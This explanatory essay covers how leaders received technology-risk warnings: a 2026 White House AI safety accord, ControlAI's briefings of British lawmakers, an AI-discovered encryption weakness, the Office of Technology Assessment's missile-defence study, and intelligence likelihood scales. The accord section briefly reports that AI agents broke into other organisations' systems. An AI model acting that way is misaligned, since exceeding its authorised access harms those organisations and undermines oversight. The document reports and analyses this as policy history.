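Comparing this with what the companies had warned of and asked for gives a better idea of what survived than the press session does.

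| Warning or request | What the companies and Trump agreed |
|---|---|
| AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems | Companies should make sure their models do not do this |
| Outside evaluators should have access inside the companies | An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls |
| Rivals need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety | Companies will meet regularly to set standards, with no waiver among the four layers |
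| Development should slow down | None of the four layers requires it |

The document that the president signed and posted under his own name included the specific dangers but not the request to slow down. This is weaker evidence about Trump than it looks, because the companies seem to have chosen the content. Zuckerberg told reporters that the industry's leaders had drafted the principles, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an order for voluntary evaluation of advanced models that Trump had signed earlier in the year, so the accord continued an approach he had chosen before the lunch.

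Johnson called the commitments voluntary, and Trump called them "morally binding". The text leaves room for later laws but creates no legal duty, and the companies were already doing some of what they promised. Outside experts disagreed about its value. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

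Trump also said, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." He was conceding that something could go wrong, which was more than he had conceded in Ireland, and placing the blame on the companies in advance.

His political incentives conflicted. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought that slowing development would be good. But MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, got some of its biggest personal donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife had given the committee $25 million. A voluntary accord gave worried voters something without limiting the donors' business. That may be a coincidence, but a leader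 who thought only of votes and money could have signed the same document without judging whether the danger was real.

### Were the companies warning in order to write the rules?

The day before the lunch, experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (published by PBS News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The accord gives this charge some support, because the companies drafted the principles and will meet to write the standards that follow.

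There is also evidence against this view. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, presumably at some loss to itself, and the July letter came from employees who would not be writing the rules. Two weeks before the halt, Anthropic had objected to Senate talks that might leave the industry to police itself, although Amodei later signed an accord that largely does so.

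The suspicion and the warning can both be right. But a president who could not check the technical claims could easily dismiss the warning because of the suspicion alone, and Trump's use of the word "conspiracy" suggests that he took the suspicion seriously or found it useful.

### Guardrails with China

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the White House five days before the lunch. He urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments nonetheless agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and that the White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence". Trump played the agreement down on the 29th, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

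Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). He also rejected global regulation of AI at the meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

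Trump had already said "We can put guardrails" in Ireland, while also listing things that wouldn't happen, so his view changed less between September and November than the headlines might suggest. The promise about military decisions would be a change, if it holds, because it sets a rule to prevent a particular danger. Nobody has shown that it came from a developer's briefing, and Xi, generals and officials on both sides had their own reasons to raise the issue.

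Many researchers use "superintelligence" for the future system they most fear, one that far exceeds human ability. The US government now uses nearly the same word for a chatbot that answers questions about passports. This may make it a little harder for American officials to tell a warning about superintelligence from a complaint about AI in general.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

At least one British minister repeated the strongest warning himself. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the International AI Safety Report in a speech in Munich and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A month earlier he had promoted the government's plan to speed up the use of AI. He had evidently heard both sides and thought Britain could have the benefits while avoiding the danger.

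ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tried to give the warning to the rest of Parliament. Its staff started in late 2024 with no contacts there. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work, described the early meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

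The briefings ended with a request to support a short public statement. The statement is itself a mixed briefing of an unusual kind:

- It cites Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- It credits specialised AI with helping science, medicine and public services, and describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security.
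- It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

Because the statement attributes the benefits to one sort of AI and the danger to another, its supporters do not have to trade them off. An MP who wants AI in hospitals can sign it without opposing that use. Such a neat separation is disputable, since companies sell the same general-purpose models to hospitals, banks and armies.

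When García Martínez first showed the statement to staff and MPs, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, a third of the lawmakers she had met had signed it. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the campaign had more than 100 supporters by February 2026. Despite the paper's title, 14 of the 140 introductory briefings were only with staff. Of the 140, 42 percent were with the House of Commons, 35 percent with the House of Lords and the rest with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

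She says parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time, so she counts signatures and introductions instead of compliments. Some objected that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answered that independent scientists and departing employees give the same warnings. One parliamentarian told her that if a system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for!" The fourth layer of the White House accord relies on much the same hope. Another stopped her halfway through and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, she brought up practical next steps earlier.

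A signature is better evidence than praise, and anybody can check it. But the members she met were not a random sample. She began with those who had shown an interest in AI, then wrote to others without an introduction. The success rate excludes those who declined to meet her, and no comparison group received a different briefing. She also reports that colleagues joined more easily once 40 or 50 members had signed, so later signatures partly reflect the influence of earlier ones.

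ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories after 16 months, according to an outside evaluation by lgonza and a co-author published on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The evaluators declared a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded. They compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it at or near the top for speed.

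That ranking depends on counting every sort of legislator together. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two houses, which makes about 46 MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons. The People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year. ControlAI's rate was about 35 MPs a year:

46 / 16 × 12 ≈ 35

ControlAI's result is still impressive, because it had about three staff and was warning of an unfamiliar danger, while the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, well-connected leaders and a cause that voters already knew. The result shows that legislators will put their names to a frightening warning, but it is poor evidence of how they would decide if a rule against superintelligence required their constituents to give something up.

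The supporters have also held two debates in the House of Lords. Eleven supporting MPs from three parties proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when lgonza's evaluation appeared in May.

Backbenchers can ask for such a power, but it needs ministers' support, and ministers hear mainly from the industry. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, government records list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies, and roughly one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. These counts don't show what was said, and executives may well discuss risks in such meetings, as Amodei did at the White House.

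### A weakness in encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that had asked Trump for a slowdown, announced a much narrower danger. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They came across the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before telling the public.

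The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the problem posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American encryption standards, which mathematicians had designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

The National Security Agency, which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, had already urged their operators on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" the same move. After a briefing from the Americans, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. It also agreed that there was no immediate threat, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026).

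This briefing was easier to act on than the one in September in almost every respect. The specialists who received it could check the mathematics themselves. The remedy was a switch that governments had been planning for years, so nobody had to invent a policy or win a vote. No company or party had an obvious interest in keeping weak encryption. The public response came from agencies, so the case does not test an elected leader's judgement. It may mainly show that a warning is easier to act on when no elected leader has to judge it.

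### Separation or something to do

Briefers might conclude from these cases either that they should present the risks separately from the benefits, so that enthusiasm for the technology does not soften the warning, or that they should describe a specific danger and say what to do about it.

| Case | Benefits in the same message? | Danger described | Action requested | Result by early December 2026 |
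|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, 2023 | Yes | Broad | A licensing agency | No such agency |
| White House, September 2026 | Yes | Broad, with specific incidents | Slower development, outside evaluators, a waiver | Voluntary controls and audits |
| ControlAI's briefings | Yes, but for a different sort of AI | Extinction | Sign a statement | 125 signatures by May |
| Encryption | No | Specific | Speed up a planned switch | Agencies urged the switch within days |

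The encryption warning was separate from any talk of benefits, but it was also specific and actionable, so we can't tell which of these mattered. The September 2026 warnings are a better test because the same people warned Trump about several things within a few weeks. The accord covered hacking by AI agents but not the slowdown, although Trump heard about both alongside talk of growth and medicine. Hawley's investigation also began with one identifiable break-in. ControlAI's experience is a smaller example, but it also suggests that separating out the risk isn't enough. Its staff spent most of each meeting on risk, and a willing listener still wanted to know what to do about it.

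On this evidence, telling leaders about a specific danger and what they could do about it probably mattered more than leaving out the benefits. But the remedies that leaders accepted also demanded little of them. Promising that models will not hack other companies required no sacrifice from a president, and old encryption was going to be replaced anyway. Slowing AI development would have risked a lead over China that Trump prized, and a more precise description of the danger from Amodei would not have changed that.

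## What technology assessment offices did with benefits and risks

Few legislators have staff who can check a technical warning such as the one about encryption, so several parliaments have set up offices to study new technologies for them. This work is called technology assessment. It is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, usually for a legislature, and it sets out choices and their consequences. The best-known office was the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995.

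### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees deciding whether to pay for a scientific programme relied on briefings from "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money if Congress approved it. The president could call on the whole scientific community, while Congress had no independent source of advice. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, admitted the same year that members had to take "a great deal on faith".

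The complaint grew sharper as Congress came into conflict with President Richard Nixon. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service (CRS) history last updated in 2020, cites the view that the new office was part of a wider attempt by Congress to recover power from him. Some members objected that the office would be one more bureaucracy. They thought CRS, which answers members' questions, or the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government, could do the job for less. They lost in 1972, but members who wanted to close the office made the same argument in 1995.

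The Technology Assessment Act required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The law gave this work to people who would not be building the technology.

### From a request to a list of options

A committee chair usually requested a study, either personally or on behalf of the senior minority-party member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board could also request one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. The board had six senators and six representatives, always split equally between the parties, and its chair alternated between the Senate and the House.

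OTA's staff then recruited an advisory panel for the study, held workshops, hired contractors for specialised work and sent drafts to outside reviewers. Panel members criticised the work but did not have to endorse it. The staff could therefore publish a finding that half the panel disliked, without softening it to get everyone's agreement. Committees of the National Academies, which also advise the government on science, generally try to agree on a recommendation.

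OTA's reports ended with options and their likely consequences but made no recommendation. This suited a legislature whose members often agree that a danger exists but reject the proposed remedy. It also suited the office. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), one director lasted less than a year because Congress disliked the direction he was taking, and his successor, John Gibbons, worked to keep the office out of controversy.

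### The missile defence study

Gibbons could not avoid controversy over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the programme that Edward Teller hoped would use his X-ray laser. In April 1984 OTA published a very critical paper on beam weapons by a consultant, Ashton Carter. According to the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, the Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons asked three analysts to review it. They praised the paper and told him not to withdraw it, though Heritage thought the analysts were unsympathetic to missile defence from the start.

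In its spending law for 1986, Congress nonetheless asked OTA for a further study, with classified and public versions, on whether missile defence was feasible and could survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology. The report accompanying the law added the question of whether anyone could produce the software. OTA could not have left these risks out, because Congress had asked about them specifically.

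The advisory panel's 18 members included executives from the defence contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, a physicist from Teller's laboratory at Livermore, and O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, who later became SDI's chief scientist. They also included David Parnas, a computer scientist who had publicly argued that nobody could make the software trustworthy. The panel brought together builders, customers and critics, who in MacKenzie's account of missile guidance tend to have quite different levels of doubt.

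### "Large enough to take seriously"

The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found "a significant probability" that the missile defense system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The public version of the report appeared in May 1988.

They reasoned from how large software programs become reliable. Programmers cannot foresee every situation, so a large program always contains errors, many of which appear only with an unusual set of inputs. Correcting one error can also introduce another. The American long-distance telephone network became highly dependable only after years of use, during which engineers found and corrected its faults.

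A missile defence would have no such trial period, because it would presumably be used in only one war. Hundreds of satellites would have to act largely by themselves, and computers would have to track hundreds of thousands of objects and choose targets with little human help. The analysts did not see how anyone could gather the data for a realistic simulation, because nobody had observed a mass missile launch amid nuclear explosions and new enemy tactics.

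OTA also defined its terms, which many of the briefers in earlier cases had not done. A catastrophic failure meant a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance. A system built to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The analysts called this threshold arbitrary and noted that others used the phrase differently. Parnas, for example, would have considered the system a failure if the country came to depend on it and then discovered a major flaw, which could happen without a war.

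They were less exact about the probability. They defined a "significant" probability as "one large enough to take seriously", so a senator could not tell whether they meant 5 percent or 50. They may have had no honest way to choose a number, but they could have ruled some out.

### How the report showed disagreement

OTA printed the replies of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office running the programme, next to its own findings.

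| Question | OTA's finding | Reply from programme officials |
|---|---|---|
| Could a first version work by the late 1990s? | Possibly, on optimistic assumptions, but it might stop only "a few up to a modest fraction" of the warheads | Even this would make a Soviet attack harder to plan and so help to deter it |
| Would the satellites survive? | Nuclear anti-satellite weapons could severely weaken the system | Protective measures could meet the threat |
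| Would the software work? | A significant probability of catastrophic failure in the first battle | The problems were manageable, and earlier weapons had entered service without complete testing |

OTA also offered its own arguments for accepting the risk of a software failure in the American defence. The United States and the Soviet Union already relied on nuclear missiles that nobody had tested in a war, and the Soviets could not be certain the defence would fail. OTA wrote that the risk "might seem acceptable" for a first version with little effect on the strategic balance.

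The treatment of benefits was just as specific. Programme officials wanted a tactic called adaptive preferential defence, in which computers wait to see where the warheads are heading and defend the targets that are easiest to save. OTA illustrated it with 2,000 warheads and 1,000 targets. Half the targets have one warhead coming at them and half have three, and the defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires at warheads at random, each one has an even chance of getting through, and the expected number of surviving targets is:

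500 × ½ + 500 × (½)³ ≈ 312

If it first covers the 500 targets facing one warhead, it has 500 interceptors left. These can save another 166 targets at three interceptors each, for a total of 666. The tactic more than doubles the number saved.

The conditions on this benefit appeared in the same box. The tactic would suit missile silos and command posts but not cities, and it might fail if the sensors could not tell warheads from decoys. To see how much a condition can matter, suppose that each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, which is an invented figure. The same plan then saves:

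500 × 0.8 + 166 × 0.8³ ≈ 485

OTA also told Congress what it would have to believe to choose the officials' plan. Building the first version before anyone had shown that later versions would work made sense only if members expected the remaining problems to be solved, were content with a defence that would weaken as Soviet missiles improved, or thought the Soviets would agree to cut their missiles. Members could reject all three assumptions without understanding the software.

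The analysts then gave Congress five options. It could accept the officials' schedule, deploy whatever was ready by the early 1990s, wait for proof that the later versions were feasible, return to a smaller research programme, or combine that smaller programme with work on defending American nuclear forces. The analysts thought most experts would agree that the technical problems were severe, but they left readers to decide how optimistic to be.

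### The missing chapters

Congress received the classified report at the end of August 1987. The public waited another eight months while OTA and the Defense Department argued about what to release. Officials from the missile defence programme eventually helped to revise the text, and the department cleared everything except the last three chapters, which covered ways to defeat the system, including attacks on its satellites.

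OTA protested in the preface that the refusal "stifles rational public debate" and that the withheld material would have told potential enemies nothing new. It then printed the missing chapters' tables of contents at the back and summarised their conclusions at the front, without the supporting analysis. This was uncertainty absorption, forced on the office from outside, but readers could see what was missing. In the Challenger case, top managers had no sign that the engineers' doubts had been left out of what they were told.

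The analysts also reported gaps in the government's own knowledge. They had repeatedly asked programme officials and contractors for an adequate study of space mines, which are satellites that would follow another satellite and blow it up. They concluded that no such study existed. No one had seriously studied what would happen if both countries put similar defences into space either, a situation that OTA thought could reward whichever side attacked first.

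### How the warning travelled and what Congress did

The press stated the software finding more strongly than the original. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, drawing on a Washington Post story, reported that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically, whereas the finding was that there was a "significant probability" of such a failure. A one-in-ten chance of losing a country's only missile defence would be large enough to take seriously, but the loss would not be likely. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputed the finding but kept its original wording.

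In July 1988 Congress authorised $4.1 billion for missile defence, about $800 million less than President Reagan had requested. It capped spending on the space-based interceptor at $85 million and set aside at least $575 million for lasers and ground-launched interceptors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$299 Billion in Defense Funds OKd*. Reagan vetoed the bill on 3 August. He argued that the limits "would cripple the very concept of a space shield" and pointed to the programme's technical progress (Reagan Library, 1988).

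The timing does not establish whether OTA's work led to the limits, although its analysts had judged that ground-launched interceptors would probably be ready before space-based ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Defense Bill Repassed Without Extra ‘Star Wars’ Funds* reported that Congress had been trying for several years to move money away from early space-based weapons. The Pentagon was also scaling back its plans because of tight budgets, opposition in Congress and doubts among scientists. OTA's report had raised some of those doubts, and members had been able to read the classified version since the previous summer. Neither article on the votes mentions OTA.

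Party politics also mattered. White House officials said privately that Reagan had vetoed the bill at the request of George Bush, who wanted to debate missile defence in his presidential campaign. The compromise in September kept the $4.1 billion but gave Reagan more freedom over how to spend it. Although the warning Congress received was unusually complete, its members still divided largely by party in July. They may have weighed the same risks differently, or decided without using the report.

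### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 and promised to make Congress smaller. OTA's budget for 1995 was $21.3 million, its highest in cash terms, and the law capped its own staff at 143. Counts that apparently included contractors put the total at about 200. For 1996, Congress gave the office $3.6 million to close down.

Closing OTA saved little money. Its last full budget would have funded the missile defence programme, at its 1988 rate, for about two days. Congress wanted to cut costs, but that doesn't explain why it chose OTA. Representative Henry Hyde, a Republican, supported a cheaper plan to cut 50 of about 190 jobs and move the rest to CRS with $15 million. The House agreed to transfer the office's functions, but the Senate's appropriations committee thought the merger would damage CRS, and the transfer did not become law.

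Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the House spending bill, praised OTA's "good, solid professionals" but said he chose it for closure because CRS and GAO had scientists who could do the same work. GAO's later output weakens that argument. It published its first technology assessment in 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had published only 16 by April 2020. A defender of the closure could answer that GAO did few assessments because Congress asked for few, which would mean that members had not needed OTA's work much.

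Critics also complained that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often came well after the decisions had been made. Many took 18 months or longer. The missile defence study reached Congress in classified form about 20 months after the law that ordered it, and reached the public after 29. It still came before the main decision, since the Pentagon did not plan to ask for full development until the early 1990s. But a two-year study could not help members facing a vote in six weeks, so OTA's staff also offered testimony, briefings and short memos.

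Accusations of bias began well before the missile defence reports. In *Fat City*, his 1980 book on government waste, the journalist Donald Lambro claimed that many OTA studies matched the views of Senator Edward Kennedy. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that the office was "obsessed" with discrediting Reagan's programme. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's life, so Republicans had reason to wonder whose questions it was answering. Richard Sclove made a more basic criticism in a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, arguing that no such study can be fully objective. Somebody has to decide which effects to count, and that decision involves values.

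But OTA had Republican defenders, and Heritage's 1984 paper called its quality controls as careful as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office. A joint project of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more centrist Brookings Institution reported in 1991 that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. Packard did not give bias as his reason in the debate, though he may just have been being polite. Perceived partisanship may better explain why Congress did not reopen the office. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* called it the most significant reason Republicans opposed reviving OTA.

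In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber compared OTA with Congress's other support agencies. He noted, as quoted in Cato Unbound, that OTA had a less formal role in making policy than they did. Members need the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates, but no bill had to wait for a technology assessment.

The common argument that OTA was closed because neither side would defend a neutral office is only partly convincing. The budget office, CRS and GAO also try to stay neutral, and all of them survived. Neutrality left OTA exposed because it had neither committed allies nor a job that Congress could not do without. If it had taken sides, the new majority might have been even more eager to close it.

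### An auditor, a four-page note and a committee of all parties

GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, began technology assessment with a trial study of fingerprint and face recognition at borders. It combined its normal auditing methods with two meetings of outside experts, 35 people in all. In 2019 it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. Congress can ask an auditor to study a technology without creating a new agency, and GAO has a reputation to protect and much other work to sustain it. But unlike OTA, it has no board with equal numbers from both parties and both chambers. Its 2025 assessment of generative AI, which produces text and images, covered effects on the environment and on people and listed policy options.

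Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, took the complaint about length seriously, and its best-known product is a note of about four pages. Its advisers interview researchers, companies, officials and campaigners, and outside experts check the draft. Like OTA, the office makes no recommendations. It published a note on AI policy in early 2024.

A busy MP might read four pages, whereas OTA's missile defence report ran to more than 270. A four-page note could hold OTA's software finding, the definition of failure and the officials' reply, but would have little room for the reasons to believe one side over the other. Readers get the conclusions without most of the evidence, and the note's writers have to choose which doubts to keep.

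Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had a technology assessment office since 1990 and pays a research institute in Karlsruhe to run it. The Bundestag's research committee chooses the subjects, members from each party group follow the studies, and the committee accepts the finished report. The parties therefore agree to look at a problem before they know what the researchers will find. This makes it harder for a party to dismiss the report as the other side's work, but a subject that one party wants to avoid may never get a study. The office can also work fast, and gave the committee a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, five months after the chatbot's release.

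| Office | Who chooses the subject | Usual product | Main protection against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, until 1995 | Committee chairs, the board or the director | Long report with options | A board split equally between the parties |
| GAO | Mostly Congress | Assessment with policy options | An auditor's methods and outside experts |
| British office | Its board of parliamentarians and experts | Four-page note | Outside review and no recommendation |
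| German office | A parliamentary committee | Long report | Agreement among the parties |

Nobody has given the same subject to all of these offices and tested what legislators learned, so the comparison is of designs, not results.

### Reports read, arguments used, decisions changed

Supporters of technology assessment offices often cite the number or quality of their reports. OTA produced about 750 publications, but that count includes background papers and workshop proceedings and doesn't measure readership. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who oversaw the office's budget, passed on colleagues' complaints that most of the studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said in 2006 that many were still useful, but neither he nor Sasser had counted readers.

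There is better evidence that people used OTA's arguments. The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw Carter's paper, presumably because it expected someone in Congress to notice it. Helms and Heritage spent years attacking the missile defence work, and newspapers reported the software finding. But a member of Congress can use a report to attack a programme without learning anything from it. Members who quoted the line about catastrophic failure against missile defence had probably opposed the programme already.

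There is little evidence that technology assessments changed decisions. According to the CRS history, OTA's assessments helped to shape laws on energy, health care, the environment and national security, but such influence is difficult to prove. On missile defence, for example, Congress moved in a direction that OTA's findings supported, but it had started to do so before the public report appeared.

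An office that makes no recommendations also has trouble showing results. GAO's auditors can count how many of their recommendations agencies adopt, and Congress's negotiators cited such adoptions when they praised GAO's technical work in 2017. If OTA set out five options and Congress picked one, the report might have mattered a great deal or not at all. OTA's neutrality therefore weakened it at budget time, when it had few successes to point to.

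If members of Congress had depended heavily on OTA, they should have looked for a replacement when it closed. According to one analysis that CRS cites, Congress asked the National Academies for more studies at first, but its requests soon returned to their earlier level. This suggests weak demand, but it could also mean that the Academies were a poor substitute, since they usually recommend a policy and many members do not want to be told what to do.

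### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA by providing money and appointing a board. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget after inflation, but the final spending law left it out. In May 2025, 34 House members, all Democrats, also requested $6 million, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). Support from only one party was unlikely to reassure members who remembered the office as partisan.

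In late October 2026 Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, introduced a bill to rebuild OTA as a Congressional Office of Technology, with four co-sponsors including Jay Obernolte, a Republican. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes several provisions that address old complaints by requiring the office to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. The bill does not specify an amount of funding. Similar bills had failed before, and Congress had only about two months left to pass this one.

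A two-week limit would help a member who needs to know before a hearing whether a company's claim is plausible. It would have been too short for the software study, which required months of collecting views from people who had built telephone networks and weapons. The bill would also let the office borrow scientists and engineers from universities, research groups and industry for up to a year. They would bring current knowledge, which matters in AI, but some would return to companies their work had affected. Bartlett complained in 1963 about advice from people with money at stake, so the office would need strict rules on who may work on what.

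In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published two other proposals. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make GAO's technology assessment office permanent in law, and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. The National Academy of Public Administration had recommended such an adviser in 2019, along with more technology assessment at GAO, after a review that Congress ordered. It did not evaluate reopening OTA because Congress had declined to reopen it for more than two decades.

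The reviewers worried less about the supply of reports than about whether anyone in Congress had time to use them. They found that committee staff numbers had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and that staff in members' own offices were overwhelmed by messages from constituents. The adviser they proposed would therefore help committees hire people who understand science. This fits the email experiment, in which better-staffed state legislatures responded more to information about AI.

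Supporters of reviving OTA have started to make the same point. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), whose title fairly describes OTA's trouble, recommends an office so useful that members of Congress bring it their questions early. That would be easier to achieve if some step in passing a law required an assessment, as members already need a cost estimate from the budget office. Such a rule would give the assessment office the formal role that Bimber found missing, but it would also give opponents of a bill a new way to delay it.

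## Ways of stating likelihood and uncertainty

A verbal probability is a word or phrase, such as "likely", that a writer uses in place of a number. For example, analysts at the US Office of Technology Assessment warned of a "significant probability" that missile defence software would fail. Officials often prefer these phrases because a number can look more exact than the evidence behind it. But two people can read the same phrase, assume quite different odds and never find out that they disagree.

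### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that drafted the agencies' joint estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent described the exchange in 1964 in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

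Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they all agreed to the sentence. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent. Learning that the board's members had misunderstood one another shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The board had issued 28 estimates before this one.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that matched phrases to odds. They started with eleven phrases but settled on five because they decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Kent pointed out that "possible" covers even very unlikely events, such as a three-legged horse winning a race. The two reserved the word for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, and allowed no adjective in front of it.

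Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at his table. Others, whom he called the "poets", accused him of giving language a bogus precision. He admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Later experiments largely supported this.

### Fixed scales

The agencies did not adopt a common scale in Kent's time. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties", according to the National Intelligence University. American analysts now follow Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts use a similar "yardstick", which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*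 (2025) sets out.

| Kent's table | American scale | British scale |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
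| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more |

The American and British scales differ slightly. A 42 percent chance of an accident is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so a minister who read both assessments could think the two governments disagreed. Kent would also have objected to the British term because it puts an adjective before "possibility".

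A fixed scale can settle what colleagues mean by a term, which Kent's board had failed to do, but it doesn't solve every problem he raised. He observed in a note that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but calling it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than the writer intends. Warnings about technology often fall in this part of the scale, where the chance of harm is below half but much too large to ignore.

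Officials could avoid the difficulty by stating likelihood as a number. The CIA recounts that the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976. By 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency's guidance said that the agency did not condone them. According to the British guidance, most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent could seem too precise.

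### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence describes how sound the basis for that estimate is, much like what van der Bles and colleagues call indirect uncertainty. A hurried reader of "we have low confidence that failure is likely" may conclude that failure is unlikely, when the writer meant that weak evidence suggests it is likely.

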